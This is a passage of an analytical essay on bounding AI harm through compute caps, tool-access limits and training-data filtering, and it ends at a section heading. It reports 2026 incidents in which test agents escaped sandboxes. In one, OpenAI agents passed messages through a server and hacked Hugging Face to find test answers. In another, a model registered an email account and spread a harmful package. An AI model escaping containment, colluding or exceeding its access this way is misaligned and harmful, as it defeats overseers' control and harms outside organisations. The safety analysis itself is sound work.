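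A cap on computation bounds harm most directly by limiting the number of tries. If each try takes 50,000 tokens, a budget of 50 million tokens allows a thousand. If each try has an overall chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is at most *np*, even when the tries are not independent. But an attacker who finds a way to make the same attempt with 500 tokens gets a hundred thousand tries from the same budget. And if the model learns from its failures, or several agents share what they find, later tries are more likely to succeed than the first, so a value of *p* measured on first tries would be too low.

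Nobody knows *p* for rare harms. Testers who run *N* independent trials and see no harm can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that *p* is below about 3/*N*. After 10,000 clean trials, *p* could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If customers then use the system a million times, *np* could be as high as 300. To bring that upper limit down to 1 per cent for a million uses, the testers would need about 300 million clean trials.

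Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed how much a short test can miss. They put 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. One request was for an email that would trick people into revealing their bank details. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6 per cent of the requests. With 10,000 randomly varied answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. The safest model, Olmo-3-7B, rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. The exact percentages deserve some caution because a second program judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63 per cent of requests would appear to have produced a harmful answer even if none had.

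They also found a way to estimate *p* from fewer answers. They altered the model's internal activity to make it less safe, collected its answers, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to write it. This let them estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. But harmless rewording of a request could change *p* by several orders of magnitude, so a value measured for one wording is not an upper bound for other wordings.

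Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by looking at the riskiest requests in a test and projecting how much riskier the worst would become as the number of requests grew. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. Such forecasts are useful to a company whose customers resemble its test users, but someone searching for the worst wording doesn't draw requests from the same pool. The inequality is more useful when a trusted system produces the options and an untrusted one only chooses among them, because testers can then measure *p* on the trusted system.

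### What a fixed amount of computation cannot do

Complexity theory, which studies how many steps a problem requires, gives an upper limit that involves no probabilities. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, start from the fact that a language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic on an input of a given length, regardless of its content. They ran the small model Llama-3.2-3B on inputs of 17 tokens and counted 109,243,372,873 operations each time, whether the input was an algebra puzzle or a request to explain renewable energy. That is about 6.4 billion operations per token, or two for each of the model's 3.2 billion parameters.

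They estimate that a model takes roughly *N*<sup>2</sup>*d* steps to process an input of *N* tokens, where *d* is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. They argue that a model cannot correctly do any task that needs more steps than this. Their examples include multiplying large matrices and checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, which by brute force means comparing about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> routes. They conclude that an AI agent often cannot check another agent's work either.

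The premise is right, but the conclusion is too strong. A model does a round of arithmetic for every token it writes, so writing a long answer takes far more computation than reading the question. The limit also matters only for large problems. Multiplying two 10-by-10 matrices takes about a thousand multiplications, a tiny fraction of 109 billion. *Reasoning models* may write thousands of tokens before answering. Sikka and Sikka say they don't believe these extra tokens close the gap, but they leave the rigorous analysis to later work. They also accept that several models working together can do more than one model can.

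Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, had already analysed an idealized *transformer*, the design behind most current language models. They found that how much the extra intermediate tokens help depends on how their number grows with the length *n* of the problem.

| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems within a small class called TC<sup>0</sup>, which a circuit of fixed depth can handle |
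| In proportion to the logarithm of *n* | At most slightly more |
| In proportion to *n* | Any problem that needs only a fixed number of internal states, updated step by step |
| In proportion to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in such a number of steps |

A transformer that answers immediately cannot, for example, reliably tell whether a route along one-way streets leads from one place to another in cities of arbitrary size, but it can if it first generates enough intermediate tokens. The first claim assumes that certain classes of problem are distinct, as most computer scientists believe.

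Merrill and Sabharwal bound a transformer's computing power from below and above by comparing it with a *Turing machine*, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape one at a time. With *t* intermediate tokens, a transformer can do anything that a Turing machine can do in *t* steps, but nothing that would take a Turing machine much more than *t*<sup>2</sup> + *n*<sup>2</sup> steps. The upper bound is a worst-case limit on computation that better training or a cleverer prompt cannot get around. But a million tokens would allow about a trillion steps, before counting factors that depend on the model's size, so this bound, like Landauer's limit, is too high to rule out much.

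*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) summarizes known results that a transformer can in principle carry out any computation if the number of tokens has no limit. These results show only that suitable parameters exist for a slightly modified transformer, and training may never find them.

Context length limits a model's computation in principle but hardly restricts it in practice. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, points out that a model with a bounded context and no randomness is equivalent to a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. But the number of states is huge, because a context of 4,096 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, can have 10<sup>20,480</sup> different contents.

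Schuurmans then removed the limit by connecting a Google model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external memory. In each cycle, a short program fetched the next prompt from the memory, inserted any stored values it referred to, and passed it to the model. The program then read the model's answer and saved the new values. With carefully written prompts, this loop reproduced a Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols that can imitate any other computer. Schuurmans did not change the model's parameters, and he could confirm that the loop reproduced the machine exactly by checking a finite number of prompts.

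The result shows that context length limits a model on its own, and that a harness with storage can lift that limit. It doesn't show that a model with external memory reasons well over long periods, because the model only looked up one rule at a time, which a program of a few dozen lines could do as well. The memory and the loop did the rest. A follow-up, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), found that even the external memory was unnecessary, because a model can use its own continuing output as memory.

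### Why a harmful act may need little computation

All these results concern problems that become harder as they grow, and few harmful acts are like that. A thief planning to rob twenty houses does not need the shortest route between them. A command that deletes a database may be ten tokens long. For a model with 100 billion parameters, generating ten tokens takes about two trillion operations, which one H100 chip running at full speed would finish in about two milliseconds.

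Finding the weakness is often the part of an attack that takes the most work, and someone may already have done it. A password may be in a leaked file, or a known flaw may have been in the model's training data. Inference compute does not include this earlier work, so it fails the first condition for a bounding quantity, a closed account.

Even original work can be cheap. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens needed to find its solutions would have cost roughly $2,000. This is not a typical price for a discovery, since Astra was unreleased and OpenAI chose which results to announce. Even so, a budget of a few thousand dollars would not have ruled out remarkable results.

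### What happens when testers raise the budget

A token limit is most likely to stop long attacks, because an agent needs tokens for every step and breaking into a well-defended network may take a skilled person days. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked with the testing company Irregular to measure how success at such tasks depends on the token budget, allowing up to 50 million tokens per attempt. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate. Models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. At the 50 million limit, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so the price alone would not deter many attackers.

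AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the same effect in human working time. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of hacking task that the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time rose from about 2 hours of skilled human work to about 14. AISI keeps the lower cap for some measurements because, as it explains elsewhere, success rates without the cap are too high to calculate these time horizons.

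One of its findings resembles a physical lower limit. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed to complete a task rose with the time the task would take a person. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. An operator might conclude that a cap of 2.5 million tokens rules out a 20-hour attack.

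But a run could use fewer tokens than any has so far, and AISI warns that the minimum may change as models improve. An agent that can save its notes might also spread the work over twelve runs of 2.5 million tokens each. The relationship between task length and token use is also imprecise. According to AISI's fitted curve, a task sixty times as long needs roughly 18 to 60 times as many tokens, but its rule of thumb, thousands of tokens for a minute-long task and millions for an hour-long one, implies a much steeper rise.

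Outside hacking, the effect of a larger budget varies widely. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models larger budgets on five standard tests and let them submit answers repeatedly. When a run grew too long for the context, the harness replaced the earlier part with a summary, a technique called *compaction*.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
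|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on the two software tests are not very informative, because the budget less than doubled. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and has a margin of 11 points either way. HealthBench is the most relevant to the search for a ceiling, because a budget more than 600 times as large hardly changed the score. But letting the models submit several answers and counting the best one raised performance by about 14 points on a related measure, so a score that has leveled off may still rise if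 the tokens are used differently.

Feedback also affects how much repeated attempts help. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the harness showed the model whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it did not. Someone trying passwords gets this feedback automatically with each attempt.

McFadyen and colleagues examined ten models on a set of short hacking tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a 32-step hacking task, Anthropic's Mythos Preview levelled off before 100 million tokens, having completed most of the steps on average. AISI had found that an earlier version of the model was still improving at 100 million tokens.

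Diminishing returns don't set an upper limit either. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and scored them with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point advantage means ten-to-one odds of winning. Making ten times as many independent attempts and keeping the best one gains exactly 400 points, because the larger group is ten times as likely to contain the best attempt. At the largest budgets, every system's overall gain fell below this rate, so building on earlier work no longer gave it an edge over starting afresh. Its solutions still improved, however. For a worst-case bound, this means that an attacker can keep making gains, though each one takes more compute.

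Mathematics allows a cleaner test of a fixed budget, because a computer can check every proof. In September 2026, the research organization Epoch AI released a set of 68 difficult problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved the month before. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that gave each model one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics that allows automatic checking. An early version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, solved 2 of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none.

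Epoch AI then ran Astra again with larger budgets and different harnesses, and the total rose to 5. The three new solutions cost between $363 and $1,384 each, so the $300 limit had excluded them, but by a factor of less than five. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, while 172 attempts on most of the unsolved problems produced no solutions. The chance of success evidently differs enormously between problems, so an average *p* is a poor guide to any one of them.

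By 29 October, people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. These solutions had no common budget, so they can't be added to the earlier comparison. But an estimate that AI could solve at most 2, or even 5, of these problems would have needed revising within two months.

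### Efficiency gains and the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold

A workshop's air tank will still hold 1.2 million joules next year at the same pressure, but what a given amount of computation can achieve changes quickly. McFadyen and colleagues found that, on four of six tests, newer models needed fewer output tokens for the problems they could solve, and that they also solved harder problems.

For training, researchers measure the change by how much less compute it takes each year to reach a level of ability that has already been reached. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated a reduction of about 3 times a year, based on data from 2012 to 2023. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated 16 to 60 times, based on models from 2023 to 2025. The higher figures may be inflated because developers increasingly tune models to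 do well on published tests, and because reasoning models save training compute partly by using more inference compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* favours a reduction of several times a year, possibly ten or more, but warns that different statistical assumptions could shift some estimates almost tenfold. It also suggests that much of the gain may come from better data.

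The disagreement matters for any fixed limit. After two years, matching a model that took 10<sup>25</sup> operations could take about 10<sup>24</sup> at the low rate of progress, or about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> at the high rate. A limit that was strict when a regulator set it could be loose before the rules take full effect.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations of training compute. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above it has "high-impact capabilities", and the developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Like the EPA's worst case for chemical plants, or the energy classes that determine who reviews an experiment at NIST, the threshold determines which models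 get closer scrutiny. It does not imply that models below it are harmless.

Heim and Koessler (2024) defend this use in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Training compute correlates with ability, developers can estimate it before they start, and outsiders can check it. It is also expensive, so a high threshold spares small firms and university researchers. Heim and Koessler recommend it only as a first filter, with safeguards based on tests of the finished model.

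Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, replies that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller, newer models often outperform much larger, older ones, and techniques applied after the main training run can add a lot of ability with little compute. A fixed threshold could therefore catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Hooker would prefer thresholds that are updated as the field changes and that combine compute with other measures of risk.

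GPT-5 gives Hooker's argument some support. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model, because the company had put more effort into the later stages of training. Ranking the two by training compute would put the weaker model above the stronger one. This is a serious problem if compute is meant to set a worst-case bound, but a smaller one if it is used as a filter, as long as the threshold is low enough to catch both models. Heim and Koessler's position is sound if regulators use their legal power to lower or supplement the threshold as methods improve.

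### Counting what comes out

Everything that a model reads and writes in one pass has to fit within its context, so context length also limits how much information can leave in that pass. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log<sub>2</sub> 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. For 1,000 tokens, this gives

$$1{,}000 \times 16.6 \approx 16{,}600\ \text{bits} \approx 2\ \text{kB}$$

A token of text carries about 2 bytes, so even the most capable model can put only about 2 kilobytes into 1,000 tokens. This limit helps bound some harms, such as a system copying out its own parameters. If the parameters fill a terabyte, a full copy would take about 500 billion tokens. If the operator limits total output to a billion tokens, at most about 0.2 per cent of the data can leave through the text. Someone might compress the file or work with a partial copy, so the operator should allow a margin.

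For most harms, the damage depends little on the number of bits. A 128-bit key, a common length for encrypting files and bank connections, fits in eight tokens. If that key unlocks a hospital's patient records, the harm depends on what the hospital has stored. A single token can be enough to approve a payment. Output length is measurable and cannot drift with better training, but it fails the third condition because it sets no ceiling on harm.

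The context limit also applies only to one pass. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, compaction began when the context reached 130,000 tokens, and runs then processed up to 30 million tokens, counting text that the model read more than once. An operator who wants to cap output has to count it across every pass, every conversation and every copy of the model.

### The same model with a better memory

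How a harness manages context can matter more than the context's length. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scores models partly on how few moves they need compared with people. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results with two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and compacts long histories.

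| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | about $38,000 | about $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | about $50,000 | about $23,000 |

The best scores with the two harnesses, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort settings. The better harness raised the score from 62.7 to 98.6 per cent at maximum effort, and from 54.8 to 99.9 per cent at high effort. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter used 49 per cent fewer tokens. In the standard harness, the most expensive run scored little more than half as much as the cheapest. Ranking these runs by cost would put them in almost the reverse order of their scores.

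OpenAI had seen the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with about a sixth as many output tokens. The context was nearly the same size in both cases. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

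The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with a score of 7.8 for Sol, although the two models had used different harnesses. Safety test results can be misread in the same way. If testers show that a model cannot complete a dangerous task within 10 million tokens, the result applies only to the harness they used. The model's operating limit has to specify the harness as well as the number of tokens, since a customer might double what the model achieves by changing two settings.

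## Tool access as a limit

A cap on tokens becomes less restrictive each time someone improves the model or the harness. A limit on what the system can access seems more durable, because an agent with no route to a bank account cannot directly take money out of it, however capable the model is and however long it runs. This limit is also the closest to existing engineering practice. Engineers already bound the damage a control program can do by listing the motors and valves wired to it, and the US military's safety standard rates software by the equipment it commands. The equivalent for an AI agent is a list of its tools, accounts and network connections.

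But an agent may be able to gain access to tools it wasn't given, unlike a program that runs a compressor, which cannot acquire a second one. For example, an agent that can read files might find a password that lets it use another system.

### What a system can reach

In 2023, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, supplied a vocabulary for this problem. They call the resources and opportunities through which a system can affect the world its *affordances*. An internet connection is one example. They then define the system's abilities relative to its affordances:

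- *Absolute capabilities* are everything the system could do if it had any affordances at all.
- *Contextual capabilities* are what it can do now, with the affordances it has.
- *Reachable capabilities* also include what it could do with any further affordances it can obtain from its present position.

In their example, GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers alone, but if it can browse the web, it can find a calculator there, so the sum is within its reachable capabilities. A stored model that nobody is running cannot hold a conversation or gain the means to do so, although its absolute capabilities are unchanged.

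The tools an operator grants determine only a model's contextual capabilities, but a worst-case bound has to cover its reachable ones. Tool access is still an attractive limit because an operator can restrict it without knowing what the model learned in training. Sharkey and colleagues recommend auditing any decision that expands a system's affordances. They also point out that a model can gain abilities from what it reads. A model that could not attack a computer unaided might be able to with an attack program's manual in its prompt.

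### Listing everything an agent could get

An analyst can estimate what an agent could reach by building up a list:

1. Write down every tool, account and network route the agent has, including everything it can read.
2. Assume the worst use of each.
3. Add whatever that use could unlock.
4. Repeat with the new entries until a round adds nothing.

If *A<sub>k</sub>* is the list after *k* rounds and *U*(*A<sub>k</sub>*) is everything that its entries could unlock, separately or together, then

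$$A_{k+1} = A_k \cup U(A_k)$$

The analyst stops when *A*<sub>*k*+1</sub> equals *A<sub>k</sub>*. The analyst must then assign a maximum damage to each entry on the final list, as in the scheme by Williams and Yampolskiy.

The second step is easier if the analyst thinks about actions instead of product names. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, recommends this approach, and its examples of actions include running code and changing permissions. If a tool with a harmless-sounding name like "report builder" runs any code the agent writes, the analyst should list it as the ability to run code.

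Suppose a company uses an agent to draft sales reports:

| Round | New on the list | What it could unlock |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A shared folder, a tool that runs code | The customer database, because a colleague saved its password in the folder |
| 1 | The customer database | The backup server, whose login is in the database settings |
| 2 | The backup server | Nothing new |

After two rounds, the worst case is the loss of both the customer records and the backup meant to restore them. Someone who looked only at the tools the company had granted might expect nothing worse than a ruined folder.

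"Could unlock" is hard to define. The list is short if the analyst counts only known passwords and permissions, but a skilled agent might get past a lock by finding an unknown flaw. To rule this out, the analyst would need an upper limit on the agent's skill. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that current tests cannot establish one.

The cautious alternative is to assume that the agent can take over any machine with which it can exchange data. This requires no estimate of the agent's skill, just as the calculation for the air tank requires no prediction of how the steel will fail. But if even one machine has an internet connection, the list would include most of the world's networked computers, and the bound would be true but too high to help with any decision.

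### Locking out a machine and locking out an agent

Lockout, which SLAC requires before repairs on hazardous equipment, solves a similar problem for machinery. Workers disconnect every energy source, padlock the switches, and then release any remaining energy, for instance by discharging a capacitor or venting a pipe. Before anyone reaches into the machine, someone presses the start button to confirm that nothing happens.

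Each step has a counterpart for an agent. The operator identifies the sources from the access list and disconnects them by closing accounts or unplugging cables. Old passwords and login sessions can still work after the operator has withdrawn a tool, so cancelling them is like discharging the capacitor. Instead of pressing the start button, a tester uses the agent's computer to try to reach the systems that should be inaccessible.

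Limiting an agent's tools differs from padlocking an electrical switch open because an agent with a difficult task may try hundreds of ways around the limit, while electricity does not search for another route. The padlock is also made of steel and the worker keeps its key, whereas the limit on an agent is usually enforced by another program, which may have flaws and may run on a machine with which the agent can exchange data.

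### A payment cap and an email account

Suppose a shop lets an agent send refunds, and the shop's bank refuses to pay out more than 500 euros a day on the agent's instructions. Over 30 days, the most the shop can lose through these payments is

$$30 \times 500 = 15{,}000\ \text{euros}$$

The figure holds whatever the agent decides. For this one kind of loss, the cap meets all five conditions for a bounding quantity. The shop still has to define the cap carefully. If the bank resets the limit at midnight, a 30-day period that starts at noon includes parts of 31 calendar days and allows a loss of 15,500 euros. If the shop runs ten copies of the agent, each with its own limit, the maximum loss rises to 150,000 euros.

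Now the shop gives the agent an email account to answer customers. The agent still cannot pay out more than 500 euros a day itself, but it can write to the shop's bookkeeper, who can approve transfers of up to 40,000 euros. One convincing request to settle an invoice could cost the shop more than two and a half times what the agent itself can pay out in a month. Email can also trigger other software, such as a supplier's system that ships goods automatically when an order arrives.

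The 15,000 euros still limits the agent's own payments, but it no longer limits what the shop could lose because of the agent. To calculate a maximum loss again, the shop would have to list every person and system the agent can write to, and the largest loss each could cause. This might be possible if the agent can write only to three colleagues, but if it can write to any address, the list is effectively endless.

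Even without email, the cap limits only spending. Five hundred euros is enough to rent a computer outside the shop's control, and that computer would be a new entry on the access list.

### How far text can move people

The email account matters more if people readily act on what they read. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

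In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and rated the statement again. In the first experiment, conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Most of the human persuaders were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics.

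| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Their average rose slightly, which could be due to chance.

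Restricting the AI did more to close the gap. When the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words and made it wait about a minute and a half before each reply, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups this number predicted persuasion well. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarizes earlier research that also found factual detail mattered more than the size of the model or tailoring the message to the reader. Limiting the speed and length of messages therefore reduces an AI's influence, but the restricted AI was still as persuasive as the best group of humans.

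In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for years. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September, five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on a new decision to donate. This fading matters for elections, but it does little to protect the shop, because a bookkeeper only has to be convinced for the few minutes it takes to approve a transfer.

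Giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than approving a suspicious invoice, and the participants had volunteered for a paid conversation with a stranger. The results are also averages, while a worst-case bound depends on the most that the most persuadable reader might do. The experiments therefore cannot be used to set a bound for the email account, but they are strong evidence against setting it at zero just because the agent can only write.

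### The breaches of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI (2026) described the test as running in a "highly isolated environment". The agents could install software through an internal server, but they were supposed to work separately and have no other connection to the internet.

Neither limit held. The agents left messages for one another on the server and used previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

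According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff had tested and validated the isolated environment. But one of the company's teams had seen an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May, and the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how serious that access was. They removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the server, and agents were online again by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's technical report that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

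Two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated. OpenAI asked them to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The account of May and June therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own investigation, which the security firm CrowdStrike helped check.

A strict list of what the agents could access would have included the route they took. The internal server was one of their tools from the start, and it had its own internet connection for downloading software. An analyst who assumed the worst use of the server would have added the internet to the list in the first round, even without knowing about the flaws.

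After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the models were told they had no internet access. Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, both believed this, but a configuration error had left the connection open. These findings come from Anthropic's own investigation with Irregular, and Anthropic was arranging a further review by METR. The two organizations it had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins, so an absence of complaints would have been poor evidence that the limit was working.

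Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Someone who watched a few thousand runs would probably have seen no break-in and might have concluded that the isolation worked. Testing the connection directly, as a worker presses the start button on a locked-out machine, could have revealed the error before the first run. Anthropic lists such a check among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

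An agent can extend its own access. In one run, the model Mythos 5 set out to publish a harmful software package in a public library, which required an account and therefore an email address. It looked for a phone number to register an email address, failed to obtain the money for one, and eventually found a free email service that let it sign up. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that the model had not targeted, and the model then used the company's passwords to get further into its systems.

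Meta disclosed a breach on 5 August. Its model Muse Spark 1.1 was not supposed to have internet access during a test, but an error by Irregular gave it access, and the model broke into another company's service. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta learned of this from Irregular. Irregular said the fault was the same one Anthropic had disclosed and did not involve an escape from isolation, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.

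Google's case happened in May but became public only in September, when Google confirmed a Wall Street Journal report. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* describes how Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during another Irregular test. The model was supposed to target a fictional company but had improper access to the internet. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's statement that Gemini stopped before doing further damage in each case, and that Google had not needed to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked. However, the limit on access had already failed by the time Gemini stopped.

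Irregular traced the cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google to one fault in its test environments, so counting them as three independent failures exaggerates how often such limits fail. The shared fault also shows that one supplier's mistake can invalidate several companies' safety claims at once.

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the public record. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the AI security company Manifold Security counted 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. Companies had fully disclosed the root cause in only 24 per cent of them.

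### Would better enforcement be enough?

A defender of access limits can reply that these incidents do not refute the idea. An agent with no route to a system cannot act on it directly, and every agent in these incidents had one. Anthropic, Meta and Google wrongly believed they had cut the connection. OpenAI had left a connected server within its agents' reach. On this view, companies should enforce the limit properly instead of looking for a different one.

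The reply is right about the logic, and it is a nearly complete answer for the configuration error. It is weaker for OpenAI, which had imposed a limit, tested it and still lost control of it. Blocking access with software is like caging a gas cylinder instead of using a smaller one, so the bound lasts only as long as the barrier does. OpenAI's new controls are an improvement because they aim to prevent one compromised service from giving access to the internet by itself, but they still rely on barriers.

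CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI considered the breach as much a failure of *alignment*, meaning how far a model acts as its developers intend, as of security. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and harness it uses for ordinary customers, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems fell, in some cases by a hundredfold or more. That is a good reason to use those safeguards in tests as well, but they make a breach less likely without making the worst case less severe.

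Even if a company enforces the limit perfectly, the agent can still misuse the tools it has. An agent that updates customer records, for example, can corrupt every record with permitted commands, so the company has to consider the worst use of each tool as well as the number of tools.

An agent can also cause harm through people who act on its answers. A model on a computer with no network connection is useful only if someone does so. Its calculations could cause a bridge to collapse if an engineer builds from them, and its staffing advice could affect a hospital's patients if a manager follows it. The company could require an independent check of every answer, but the bound would then depend on the quality of that check.

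Several agents together can do things that none could do alone. One agent might have access to the payroll but not to email, and another to email but not to the payroll. If they share a folder, the first could leave the payroll there for the second to send out. OpenAI's agents pooled their discoveries in this way, through a server that nobody had meant them to use for messages. A company therefore has to combine the access lists of any agents that can leave information where others will find it, and do so again whenever someone adds an account or a tool.

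Finally, the limit applies to one installation of a model, not to the model itself. Sharkey and colleagues include theft and open publication among the ways a system can spread. Someone who steals a copy, or downloads one that the developer has published, can connect it to any tools they like. The shop's 500-euro limit would not apply to that copy, and the only restrictions left would be those the model learned in training.

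## Training data as a limit

A stolen copy of a model contains only the knowledge the original gained in training, whatever tools the thief connects to it, so a developer could try to limit that knowledge instead of the tools. If the developer removes every document about making biological weapons before training, the finished model should contain no information on the subject to reveal, just as a plant that stores no chlorine cannot leak any. This would be the first of Haddon's ten strategies, which is to avoid creating the hazard.

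Most safeguards on language models leave hazardous knowledge in the parameters. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests or runs a second program that screens its answers. But users keep finding *jailbreaks*, wordings that get past the refusals, and anyone who holds the parameters can train the refusals away. If the model never learned the hazardous material, no jailbreak can extract it, so the developer doesn't have to foresee the wording of an attack.

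Removing 99 per cent of the chlorine from a tank limits any leak to the remaining 1 per cent, but removing 99 out of 100 copies of a recipe from training data leaves one complete recipe. A model can learn a good deal from small remnants. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through its English training documents.

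### A test on biological threats

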